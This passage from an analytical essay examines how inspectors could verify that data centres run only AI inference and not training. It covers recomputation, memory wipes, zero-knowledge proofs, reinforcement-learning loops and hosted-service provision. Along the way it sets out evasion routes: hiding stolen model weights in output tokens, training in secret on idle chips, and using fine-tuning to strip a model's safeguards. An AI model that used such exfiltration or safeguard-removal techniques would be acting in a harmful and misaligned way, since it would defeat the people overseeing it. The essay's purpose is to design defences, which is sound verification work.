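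Another option is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that its version slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the version it built for its V4 models. These programs still give different results on different types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that gives identical results across GPU generations by using only basic operations that all of them round the same way. An alternative called Hawkeye is about ten times slower than normal computation, which would be far too slow for serving users but may be acceptable for recomputing a few thousand samples.

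If exact repetition isn't possible, the server can test whether each recorded token was a plausible choice given the seed and normal rounding differences. According to *DiFR* (2025), such tests will probably remain necessary for services that use several kinds of chips and software. These tests leave some room for hidden data because the verifier has to accept small differences. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a test on a 30-billion-parameter model left less than 0.5% of the output's information capacity available for hiding data, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Stealing a 1-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

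### Who has to trust the recomputing server

Each government would want the recomputing to run on its own server. The server handles the prover's weights, code and users' messages, so the prover has to worry that a server built by the verifier will leak them. But if the prover built the server, the verifier has little reason to trust the results.

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya proposes placing at least three machines from different supply chains in the prover's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every machine receives the same data and recomputes the same samples, and they release a verdict only if they all agree. They have no other connection to the outside. Each side has to trust only its own machine and some glass splitters and one-way optical links, which both sides can inspect under a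 microscope.

Large models need powerful accelerators, which are too complicated to inspect completely. Each side could therefore put a simple processor that it trusts in charge of ordinary accelerators. The processor gives the accelerators the recorded input but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised accelerator can't copy it and has to do the calculation to get the right answer.

Engineers in nuclear arms control have worked on a similar problem. The CIVET system measured radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether the warhead passed, to keep its design secret. AI recomputation needs much more complicated machines, and Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. He presents his design as a working draft and lists many open questions, including how to power the room securely and how many failed checks to tolerate before investigating.

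### Proofs of compartmentalization

Somebody has to decide whether the declared program is allowed, which is easy if the list of permitted programs is short but hard if companies keep changing their code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a test that does not require reading the program. The test is whether a data centre's work is compartmentalized, meaning that the prover can reproduce each output separately, using only a fixed copy of the model, a small amount of input and a limited amount of computation.

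Inference meets this condition easily. A million-token request to DeepSeek-V3 is about 2 megabytes and takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to process, excluding attention. The model stays the same for every request, so the verifier can hold a hash of it from the start.

A training step depends on the weights and optimizer state from the previous step. For DeepSeek-V3, these and the gradient come to 10.7 terabytes, about 5 million times the size of the long request. The prover can't include them in the fixed copy because they change at every step. Rebuilding them by repeating the whole run would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 45 million times as much computation as the request. A frontier training run therefore breaks either the limit on input or the limit on computation. The paper argues that this holds even for training algorithms designed to pass the test.

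The test would make trust easier because the verifier doesn't have to see code, weights or messages. But it gives a much smaller margin against fine-tuning. The 42 million adapter weights in a typical LoRA set for Llama 3.1 8B need about 670 megabytes of training state, only 340 times as much as the long request. Services that accept video would also need a higher input limit. The paper's claim is about frontier training runs, so an agreement that banned all training would need further measures.

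### Wiping memory

A prover can't build up a secretly trained model if the verifier regularly makes it erase everything. After each erasure, the prover reloads an approved model, whose hash the verifier can check. DeepSeek-V3's compressed weights would take about 13 seconds to load over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, so most of the delay comes from the erasure.

To prove that the memory is empty of anything else, the prover fills it with data that the verifier has chosen. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, by an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, describes tests of a method called proof of secure erasure:

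1. The verifier sends a random seed.
2. The prover uses the seed to calculate a value for every location in memory. Each value is a hash of several earlier ones, so nobody can calculate it without first calculating those.
3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows only about a millisecond for each reply. In that time, the test processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes, but rebuilding a missing value would take at least 65,536. The prover can answer in time only if it has stored the value.

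The prover has to fill all its memory at once, except for the space the wiping program needs, because it could otherwise move data between devices during the check. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, the team overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. They also estimated that wiping one server tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system, without disks, would take about 43 minutes, based on how quickly a server with H200 GPUs could calculate the values.

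Disks are much slower. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 tray would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might shorten this. Amodo Design also suggests looking for data centre designs that keep storage outside the trays. The wipe would still miss some memory, such as the space for drivers, although the team hopes to reduce this to less than a gigabyte. Network switches also contain memory, and nobody has worked out how to wipe it.

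A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of a service's time. Combined with a cap on traffic, it could be quite effective at preventing the training of a large model. At 1 megabyte per second, an uncompressed gradient for DeepSeek-V3 would take more than 15 days to leave a pod, so a daily wipe would erase the work long before the transfer finished. Heavy compression of the gradient would make the wipe considerably less effective.

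### Accounting for all the work

Recomputation shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done other work as well. To rule this out, a verifier can try to show that the declared work would have kept the chips fully occupied. In the check described in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the verifier recomputes some outputs to confirm that the records are true, measures the chip time or memory the declared requests need, and compares this with what the data centre has.

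If the verifier counts arithmetic operations, an honest operator may leave almost two thirds of an H100's capacity unexplained, because memory speed limits decode. Chip time is a better measure, since the verifier can run the same requests on the same kind of chip and time them. But if the declared software is inefficient, the verifier will overestimate how long the chips spent on those requests. Demand also falls at night, and the operator then needs to give the idle chips work that the verifier can check.

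The prover can fill any memory the declared work doesn't need with random data, leaving no room for an undeclared model. The verifier then checks that the data is there, using a timed test like the one by Monfared and colleagues. This is difficult in a busy service because the KV cache constantly grows and shrinks, and each check has to distinguish a chip's own memory from memory elsewhere in the data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* notes that nobody has yet publicly shown that a timed challenge over the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

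Full accounting is particularly important for reinforcement learning, since a data centre that secretly generates rollouts is doing nothing but inference.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might one day replace the locked room and its three servers. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces the verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how this works for a neural network, where the private numbers are the weights, the prompt and the intermediate results. The prover writes the forward pass as a huge set of equations, commits to the values in them, and answers random questions that test all the equations together. A prover who used a wrong value would almost certainly be caught.

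Such proofs take far more computation than the forward pass they verify. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. The forward pass itself takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an A100 can do in about 0.4 seconds at 40% of its peak speed, so the proof took almost 2,000 times as long. An older system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a forward pass by a model with only 81 million parameters.

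The prover can wait for the verifier to pick a sample of answers and prove only those, since proving every answer would be impractical. At zkLLM's speed, 300 proofs would take 67 hours on one A100. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calculates how much compute this would take for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the GPUs only produced proofs, they could check about 11,000 requests a day. If none of those checks failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet.

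Sampling probably makes the amount of computation manageable, but these figures are optimistic. The estimate for the larger model assumes that computation keeps growing only with the square root of model size, which nobody has tested at frontier scale. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* finds that memory capacity limits what a system can prove. Real requests are also longer than 2,048 tokens. An AI agent's can run to 100,000, and a proof for one that long would take at least several dozen times as much computation. zkLLM also replaces the GPU's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so its results can differ slightly from what the service sent.

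Newer systems address some of these problems. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove the arithmetic that a commercial service actually performs, while hiding the model's design as well as its weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to its intermediate results and reveal only a few that the verifier selects. This takes milliseconds instead of hundreds of seconds, but gives weaker assurance because most results go unchecked.

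Training is harder to prove than inference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate that a usable prototype would take about three years to build and add less than 10% to the cost of training. They also note that earlier systems had not scaled past about 13 billion parameters, and they list thirteen open problems. Proofs of training would be useful in the separate training centres that some agreements allow.

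Even a perfect proof of inference shows only that the declared model gives a given answer to a given prompt. *FlashProve-Next* acknowledges that the proof doesn't show which GPU did the work or what else that GPU was doing. An inference-only agreement would still need taps, wipes or accounting to rule out other work.

### What would be enough

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that reaching any one of three thresholds would make training with today's algorithms impractical.

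| Measure | Threshold | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or memory that declared work accounts for | More than 95% | No complete demonstration |
| Time between memory wipes | A few minutes | A wipe would itself take about 43 minutes, without disks |
| Share of output that could carry hidden data | Below 0.01% | Below 0.5% with statistical checks; exact repetition for a small model, but not in a full system |

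The first threshold is based on the assumption that a country could hide about 5% of its compute from inspectors anyway. Such a country would gain little by misusing less than 5% of its declared compute. Wiping memory every few minutes would leave too little time to load an undeclared model over a capped link. If less than 0.01% of the output were unexplained, too little could get out to be useful for training.

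When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that had reached any of the thresholds. In a later note, the author predicts prototypes of some of these measures within months and considers memory accounting and recomputing outputs the most likely to work. Published results still fall short of the thresholds. Power readings can't fill the gap in accounting, since even Kimpson, Baker and Graham's best figure left 5.9% of a machine's capacity open to hidden work. Exact recomputation looks closest to meeting the thresholds, because Cankaya's method would leave no rounding differences to hide data in. The method still needs a test on a large service with real taps and a team trying to defeat it.

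The essay estimates that reaching one threshold would slow training for at least a year, until developers found algorithms that work within the limits. The estimate excludes periods when AI systems rapidly speed up research, because those systems might find such algorithms much sooner.

### Compute that nobody declares

These checks apply only to accelerators that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the known ones. The necessary strictness of checks on declared compute depends on how much compute remains hidden.

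The AI Futures Project expects Plan A's inspectors to miss 1.5% of existing chips, but undeclared compute is 0.1% of the world's total at the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assumes 5% would stay hidden, partly because intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons had a median error of about 15%.

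Suppose the checks make training in declared data centres k times slower. If a share u of all compute is undeclared, the declared part can do as much training as the undeclared part when k is (1 − u)/u:

| Undeclared share of compute | Slowdown at which both parts can do equal amounts of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 times |
| 1.5% | about 66 times |
| 5% | 19 times |

A thousandfold slowdown is therefore a sensible goal only if undeclared compute is near the bottom of Plan A's range. With 1.5% undeclared, even stopping all training in declared data centres would leave total training only about 6% lower than a thousandfold slowdown would. The money would then be better spent on finding hidden chips. This comparison assumes that declared and undeclared compute are used for separate training runs, and a country that combined them could do more.

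An agreement also can't prevent the training of models small enough to train on hidden compute. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and 0.1% of them were hidden in one country. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those 20,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five days, however well inspectors checked the other 99.9%. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them about four years.

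## Training that consists mostly of inference

Most checks on inference-only compute look for signs of training on a particular chip or cable, such as a backward pass, optimizer state in memory or gradient-sized network traffic. In reinforcement learning, most chips show none of these signs. They run a model and generate outputs, as they would for customers, while a smaller group of chips uses the results to update the model. Developers also use inference to generate much of the text they train new models on.

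### The reinforcement-learning loop

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software makes whatever worked more likely next time. Developers use this mainly after pretraining, to improve a model's reasoning and teach it to write software or use tools. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths and programming problems. Each round had four steps:

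1. Inference machines took 256 problems and wrote 16 answers to each, making 4,096 rollouts.
2. Software scored the rollouts. It compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran programs against a set of tests.
3. Training machines ran forward and backward passes over the rollouts and updated the weights eight times, using 512 rollouts each time.
4. The training machines sent the new weights to the inference machines for use in a later round.

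Only the third step needs backward passes. The first is ordinary inference, and the fourth just copies data. Scoring often needs no accelerator, though some developers also have a model judge the answers, which adds more inference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter model from the startup Reflection AI, describes a judge model that could overrule the automatic tests. At a later stage, two specialised versions of Beam assessed Beam's outputs token by token, which also takes only forward passes.

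*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect's next model learned from its scores. The software takes each answer's score and subtracts the average score of all the answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers score the same, every result is zero and the model can't learn from them, so the software discards them.

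Hard problems therefore take a lot of inference. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The inference machines would have to generate nearly seven groups, on average, for each useful one. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference to take an even larger share of the compute as models attempt harder tasks.

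### How developers divide their chips

Developers usually assign generation and training to separate chips so that both can run at once. Several open training reports state how many chips went to each task, including *Olmo 3* (2025) for two model sizes and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) for a small run.

| Model | Hardware that trains | Hardware that generates | Of 1,000 accelerators, how many only generate |
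|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 667 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 8 nodes | 20 nodes | 714 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 16 nodes | 44 nodes | 733 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 2 nodes | 7 nodes | 778 |
| Beam | 1,920 GPUs | 8,576 GPUs | 817 |

Beam's developers used 8,576 of their 10,496 GPUs (81.7%) only for generation and the rest for training. They produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. INTELLECT-2 had a similar balance, with about 4.5 times as much compute for inference as for training.

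The training hardware may also spend much of its time idle. In the Olmo 3 runs, it waited for rollouts 75% of the time. Counting only the time it was working, *Olmo 3* estimates that inference used about 14 times as much compute as training for the smaller model and 5 times as much for the larger one. (The same calculation for the larger model would give 10, so 5 may be too low.)

These are shares of hardware, and the shares of arithmetic can be very different. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if a developer trained once on every token it generated, generation would account for only a quarter of the operations. Generation uses most of the chips partly because decode leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle, and partly because developers discard many rollouts. AI agents also add inference work by submitting a growing conversation history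 at each turn. During much of Beam's training, the machines processed more uncached input tokens than they generated output tokens, even though more than 94% of the input was cached.

### How old the weights can be

In the simplest loop, the inference machines wait for each update, and the training machines then wait for the next rollouts. Most recent systems let both groups work continuously, so some rollouts come from older weights. *DORA* (2026) expresses the limit on their age as v − w ≤ K, where v is the training machines' current weight version and w is the version that produced the rollout. With K = 4, training machines at version 20 can use rollouts from version 16 but not from version 15.

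The software can partly correct for a rollout's age. For each token, it divides the token's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated it. The software then multiplies the token's influence on the update by this ratio. For example, if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio is 1.5. Senghaas and colleagues ignore tokens whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5, because very large corrections can make training unstable.

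Limits on the age of rollouts vary. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe training with rollouts at most one step old. The limit is two versions in *CaPtain* (2026), which trains models to control robots, and between two and eight versions in the five runs of *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). INTELLECT-3's software discards any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model. Beam's software has no fixed limit, but its developers monitored the age of the rollouts and slowed generation when it rose.

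Jaghouar and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model before the main INTELLECT-2 run and found that rollouts up to four steps old did no harm. The tolerable age depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) examines how the two interact.

New weights can reach the inference machines in under a second, as in CaPtain. INTELLECT-2 used volunteers' computers around the world, so sending 62 gigabytes of weights took an average of 14 minutes, during rounds of about 22 minutes. INTELLECT-3 took about 25 minutes per step, so eight versions lasted a little over three hours. Its inference machines paused briefly to load new weights, then continued the answers they had started. Without this, each step would have taken more than twice as long.

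The inference machines in all these runs therefore need new weights many times a day, even though they run only forward passes.

### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data is simpler because the generating model can stay the same. Developers usually start with existing documents, since a model that invents text freely tends to repeat itself and may introduce errors. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process for a model with 400 billion parameters. The data company DatologyAI selected good web pages and had models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a teacher. It did the same for code and for text in other languages.

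DatologyAI produced more than 8 trillion tokens this way. The full training mix for Trinity Large contained 20 trillion tokens, so about 40% of it was synthetic if it included all of this text. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from the mix. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar, smaller effort by Nvidia, which used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens. Before releasing the dataset, Nvidia had a model check its quality and remove about 10.6% of the tokens, which slightly improved the results of training on it.

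A few developers train only on synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, with randomly chosen difficulty, language and style. Another model wrote the reasoning and answer, using that passage and a related one. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that models trained on the data would learn not to answer everything confidently.

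A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than versions trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, but it did much worse than a similar-sized Qwen model on tests of broad web knowledge. All the models trained on SYNTH were small, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, with about 1 billion active for each token.

Generating synthetic data for a large model takes much less compute than training the model on it. Earlier research cited in *It's All Training* found little benefit in rewriting text with a model of more than about 3 billion parameters. A model of that size uses about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 28 times as much. Synthetic data can therefore make up a large share of a model's training data even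 though generating it takes only a small share of the compute.

The amount that a cluster can produce depends mainly on the size of the generating model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, generated more than a trillion tokens in experiments that took 12.7 GPU-years. That is about 2,500 tokens per second for each GPU. Other published speeds for larger models give this range for 1,000 GPUs:

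| Basis for the estimate | Tokens per second for each GPU | Tokens from 1,000 GPUs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, using Meta's figures from 2024 | 300 | 0.8 trillion |
| Hugging Face's experiments | 2,500 | 6.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-R1, upper figure in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* | 10,000 | 26 trillion |

At Hugging Face's speed, 1,000 GPUs would take about 37 days to generate as much synthetic text as DatologyAI made for Trinity Large. At the highest speed, the same GPUs could produce more tokens in a month than DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on, although quantity alone would not make the text useful.

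### Why separate inspections can miss the process

If an agreement forbade backward passes in inference data centres and inspectors checked each machine separately, 817 of every 1,000 accelerators in a run with Beam's proportions would pass inspection. Those 817 would still supply most of the training run's compute, and the other 183 could be in another building or country. INTELLECT-2 showed that inference and training machines can work together over the internet.

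An inspector who looks only at the training machines would also see a fairly small operation. Each step of INTELLECT-3's training used 4,096 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens, or up to 268 million tokens in total. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so the forward and backward passes took at most about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. At 25 minutes per step, the updates would take at least nine days to reach 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires no notice below that amount. Reaching the draft's upper limit for finished models, 10²³ FLOP, would take about three months. These totals exclude the compute used to generate the rollouts, which a rule might or might not count as training.

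The training hardware for a smaller model might escape inspection altogether. If each node has the usual eight GPUs, the smaller Olmo 3 model used 16 H100s for training, which is the largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored. The operator of the inference data centre would report no training. A party with a lot of inference compute and a little training compute can therefore do more than an inspector would expect from either one alone.

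Bandwidth limits can block some of this training, because the new weights have to reach the inference machines. Rollouts need little bandwidth. Even if every INTELLECT-3 rollout had been the maximum length, its 352 generating GPUs would have sent only about 360 kilobytes per second at two bytes per token. Weights need much more. Sending INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes of weights would take 17 hours at the cap of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, and the training machines would complete about 47 rounds in that time. At Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes per second, it would take about eight minutes, which is less than it took in the actual run.

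A developer can also train only LoRA adapters, which are much smaller than the full weights, and send those instead. The five runs on Nemotron 3.5 Super did this. Sending an 84-megabyte adapter for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 84 seconds at 1 megabyte per second, or about 11 minutes at 125 kilobytes per second.

Open reports give mixed evidence about how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose only from 76.6% to 78.8%, and it became slightly worse at following instructions. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the same test. Z.ai, the Chinese company that made its base model, had finished its own version, which scored 84.6%. Some of INTELLECT-3's gain over that version came from supervised fine-tuning. Beam kept improving as its developers spent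 more on reinforcement learning, and they saw no sign of a plateau. The largest gains are therefore likely when a developer starts with a strong base model and can afford a large run.

### Fixing the weights

An agreement could require inference machines to run only declared models whose weights never change. This would break the reinforcement-learning loop at its fourth step, because the inference machines could not load an update every few minutes or hours. It would also stop training that uses only forward passes, since those methods still have to change the weights. The rule would have to cover adapters too.

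Prime Intellect has already used checks of this kind for a different purpose, to verify that the untrusted volunteers generating rollouts for INTELLECT-2 were using the latest weights. Each volunteer's computer calculated a hash of the weights it had downloaded and compared it with the official one. While generating an answer, it also recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. Prime Intellect's own machines later processed a sample of the answers and compared the fingerprints. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the machines processed all the tokens in parallel. An inspector could use similar checks to confirm that the weights had not changed.

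Keeping an approved model's weights fixed does not stop it from generating synthetic data or a single round of rollouts, whose best answers a developer can use for supervised fine-tuning. For example, before INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect fine-tuned it on about 208 billion tokens of maths, code, science and tool-use data. DeepSeek-R1 had generated the reasoning in that data, and doing so did not require any change to its own weights.

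### Accounting for the work

A second option is to account for nearly all the work that inference machines do, which leaves little capacity for undeclared rollouts. The records would also show the changing weights of a reinforcement-learning run, even without a check for backward passes.

Accounting is less effective for synthetic data. If an approved model rewrites a web page, recomputation will confirm that it did so, but not whether the text is meant for training. For that, the records would have to show who ordered the text and what they planned to do with it, which checks that keep prompts secret are designed to omit. An agreement could instead count large orders for text as research, or limit how much one customer can buy. Both rules would need exceptions for ordinary bulk work, such as translating a government's archives.

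A tight cap on link bandwidth would at least limit how much text the GPUs could send out. At 125 kilobytes per second for every 128 GPUs, and two bytes per token, 1,000 GPUs could send out about 1.3 trillion tokens a month, a fifth of what they could produce at Hugging Face's speed. The same limit would apply to text for ordinary users.

### Controlling the training machines

The third option is to control the machines that run backward passes. This covers both rollouts and synthetic data, because neither changes a model until some machine trains on it. An agreement could require all substantial training to happen in declared training centres, and count the compute used for rollouts and synthetic data towards each run's total, wherever the inference takes place. An inspector would then see one large run instead of a small training job and an apparently unrelated inference service.

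For reinforcement learning, however, the training cluster can be small enough to fall below the threshold for inspection. Lowering the threshold would bring many more clusters under inspection, including ones that hospitals and universities use. Fixing the weights in the inference data centres would make a lower threshold less urgent, because a small unmonitored cluster could update a model but could not use the large data centres to generate the next rollouts. Inspectors would still need a procedure for approving new models that is slow enough to prevent anyone from using it to send an update every few hours.

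There are fewer ways to prevent training on synthetic data, because fixing the weights of the model that wrote the text makes no difference once the text exists, and a country could keep the text for years or send it abroad. But a developer who wants to pretrain a frontier model on it still needs a large training cluster, which is easier for inspectors to find than the small one that can be enough for reinforcement learning. An inference-only agreement can therefore allow a lot of synthetic data if it covers everywhere such a cluster could operate. If it covers only the recipient, the provider should assume that the recipient can supply trillions of tokens to a training run elsewhere.

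## Hosted services and raw compute

A provider can avoid most of this inspection by offering a hosted service, in which it keeps the accelerators and recipients can only use the model it runs on them. Because the provider operates the machines, it knows whether they are being used for training. Nearly all the difficulty of detecting hidden training arises with raw compute, which the recipient programs itself.

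Hosted services suit gifts much better than conversions, because a rival that already owns large data centres is very unlikely to trade them for accounts on someone else's. If the provider is bound by an agreement, the other parties still have to check its data centres.

### Five forms of provision

The most limited form of provision is access through an interface. People use a website or app, or the recipient's software sends prompts to an API (application programming interface), which returns answers. In a managed deployment, the provider sets aside part of its cloud for the recipient, who chooses from the available models and decides who may use them. A provider can also build a site on the recipient's territory and run it with its own staff. The recipient can instead rent machines, logging in to servers in the provider's data centre and installing its own code, or it can own the chips.

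These forms differ in who controls the weights, the software, the building and the scheduler, which is the program that decides what runs on which chips and when.

| Form | Weights | Software | Scheduler | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Managed deployment | Provider, though the recipient chooses the model | Provider | Provider, within the recipient's reserved capacity | Provider |
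| Provider-run local site | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, under the recipient's laws |
| Rented machines | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient, on the machines it rents | Provider |
| Owned chips | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |

The division of control largely determines what else can happen:

| Form | Training that remains possible | Checks needed | If the provider withdraws |
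|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Fine-tuning, if the provider sells it; training elsewhere on the model's outputs | Limits on fine-tuning and bulk orders | Service stops at once |
| Managed deployment | The same, plus the use of any custom weights the provider agrees to load | The same, plus a record of every new set of weights | Service stops at once, and the recipient loses any custom version it has no copy of |
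| Provider-run local site | As for a managed deployment | The same, plus protection of the weights from the host country | Provider can erase the weights; the host may keep the building and the chips |
| Rented machines | Any training that fits on them | Monitoring of workloads, recomputation and cumulative counting | Recipient loses the machines but keeps whatever it has copied out |
| Owned chips | Any training that fits on them | The same, plus inspectors on site and a search for other chips | Chips keep working, without repairs or updates |

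The biggest change comes when a provider rents out machines, because the recipient then chooses what code to run. Heim and colleagues draw the same boundary in their scheme for cloud oversight, which covers companies that rent out hardware but not those that sell access to a ready-made model. Under the scheme, the rental companies would verify customers' identities and refuse machines to anyone without a required licence. Even so, a cloud company can't tell what data a customer trains on without seeing the customer's code and files.

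A managed deployment also needs a limit on how often the provider loads new weights, so that the recipient can't use it to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. A limit of one new set of weights per week would make such a run impractically slow but would barely affect a hospital running inference.

### Fine-tuning as a service

Many AI companies have sold fine-tuning through the same interface as their models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains an adapter or a copy of the model on them and stores the result under a private name. The customer can then send prompts to the new version but never receives its weights. Some companies also offer reinforcement learning, for which the customer supplies tasks and a program that scores the answers.

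Fine-tuning through a hosted service is training, even though the recipient has no direct access to accelerators. It is unusually easy to control because the provider knows exactly how many tokens it trained on and can keep a running total for each model. Fine-tuning services are therefore a practical way to allow local adaptation while broadly banning training inside inference data centres.

Some services give the customer much more freedom. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets customers write the training program on their own computers. Their program calls functions that run forward and backward passes, update an adapter or generate text on the company's GPUs, and customers can download the finished adapter. Using Tinker is close to renting machines for training, although customers access it through an API. An agreement therefore has to list the functions that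 an API may offer, rather than simply permit "API access".

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many requests it had previously refused. The provider of a hosted service can screen the examples and test the fine-tuned model before releasing it. With raw compute, only the recipient could do either.

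### One allocation, two routes

Suppose an agreement promises a country of 10 million people the use of 2,000 H100s, and the country wants to use a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, together they produce 173 billion tokens a day, or about 17,000 per person.

The country could take its compute as access to a model through an interface, with a daily allowance of tokens that its government would divide among ministries, hospitals and schools. If the health ministry wanted the model to write discharge letters in the national language, it could upload 50 million tokens of examples, and the provider would train the model on them three times. This would take 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.3% of what Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows without notice.

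Suppose a national laboratory then asks for a tenth of the allowance to write synthetic text. In a year it would have 6.3 trillion tokens, more than 40% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. The provider would notice such a large order and could ask about it or refuse. But if the laboratory spread the order over many ordinary-looking accounts, the provider would have to read prompts to detect it.

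The country could instead take the allocation as rented machines. The model's compressed weights are slightly too big for a server with eight H100s, so each copy occupies two servers, and the country runs 125 copies. Demand halves at night, which leaves 1,000 chips idle for eight hours. At 40% of their peak speed, they could do 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in that time. One night's training would exceed the draft's limit for runs without notice, and 88 nights would reach the draft's ceiling for a new model, 10²⁴ FLOP. Patients and schoolchildren would see no difference in the service. The provider would have to detect the training through power readings or recomputation, or prevent it by switching off the idle machines.

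If the provider withdraws interface access, every service stops the same day, including the health ministry's version of the model. If it withdraws rented machines, the country also loses its capacity, but its engineers can copy out the weights and code in advance, along with any model they trained at night, and move to another company as soon as they find enough chips. Interface access is clearly better for the provider's purpose, but the country has good reasons to prefer the machines.

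### Export packages and Gulf data centres

The American government is promoting AI exports in packages that combine several of these forms. The Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages between April and June 2026, and reported 78 applications in its July statement, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, it chose the first 33 groups. Each package had to cover hardware, data, models, security and applications, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.) American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments, and chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referral for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support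 for single deals without offering every layer.

A full package does not necessarily give the buyer hardware. The software company Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud architecture on American infrastructure, so the buyer gets a managed service. Another could include a whole data centre. None of the announced requirements distinguishes inference from training.

Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A condition restricting training would fit that approach, since the government already offers faster reviews in return for a qualifying package.

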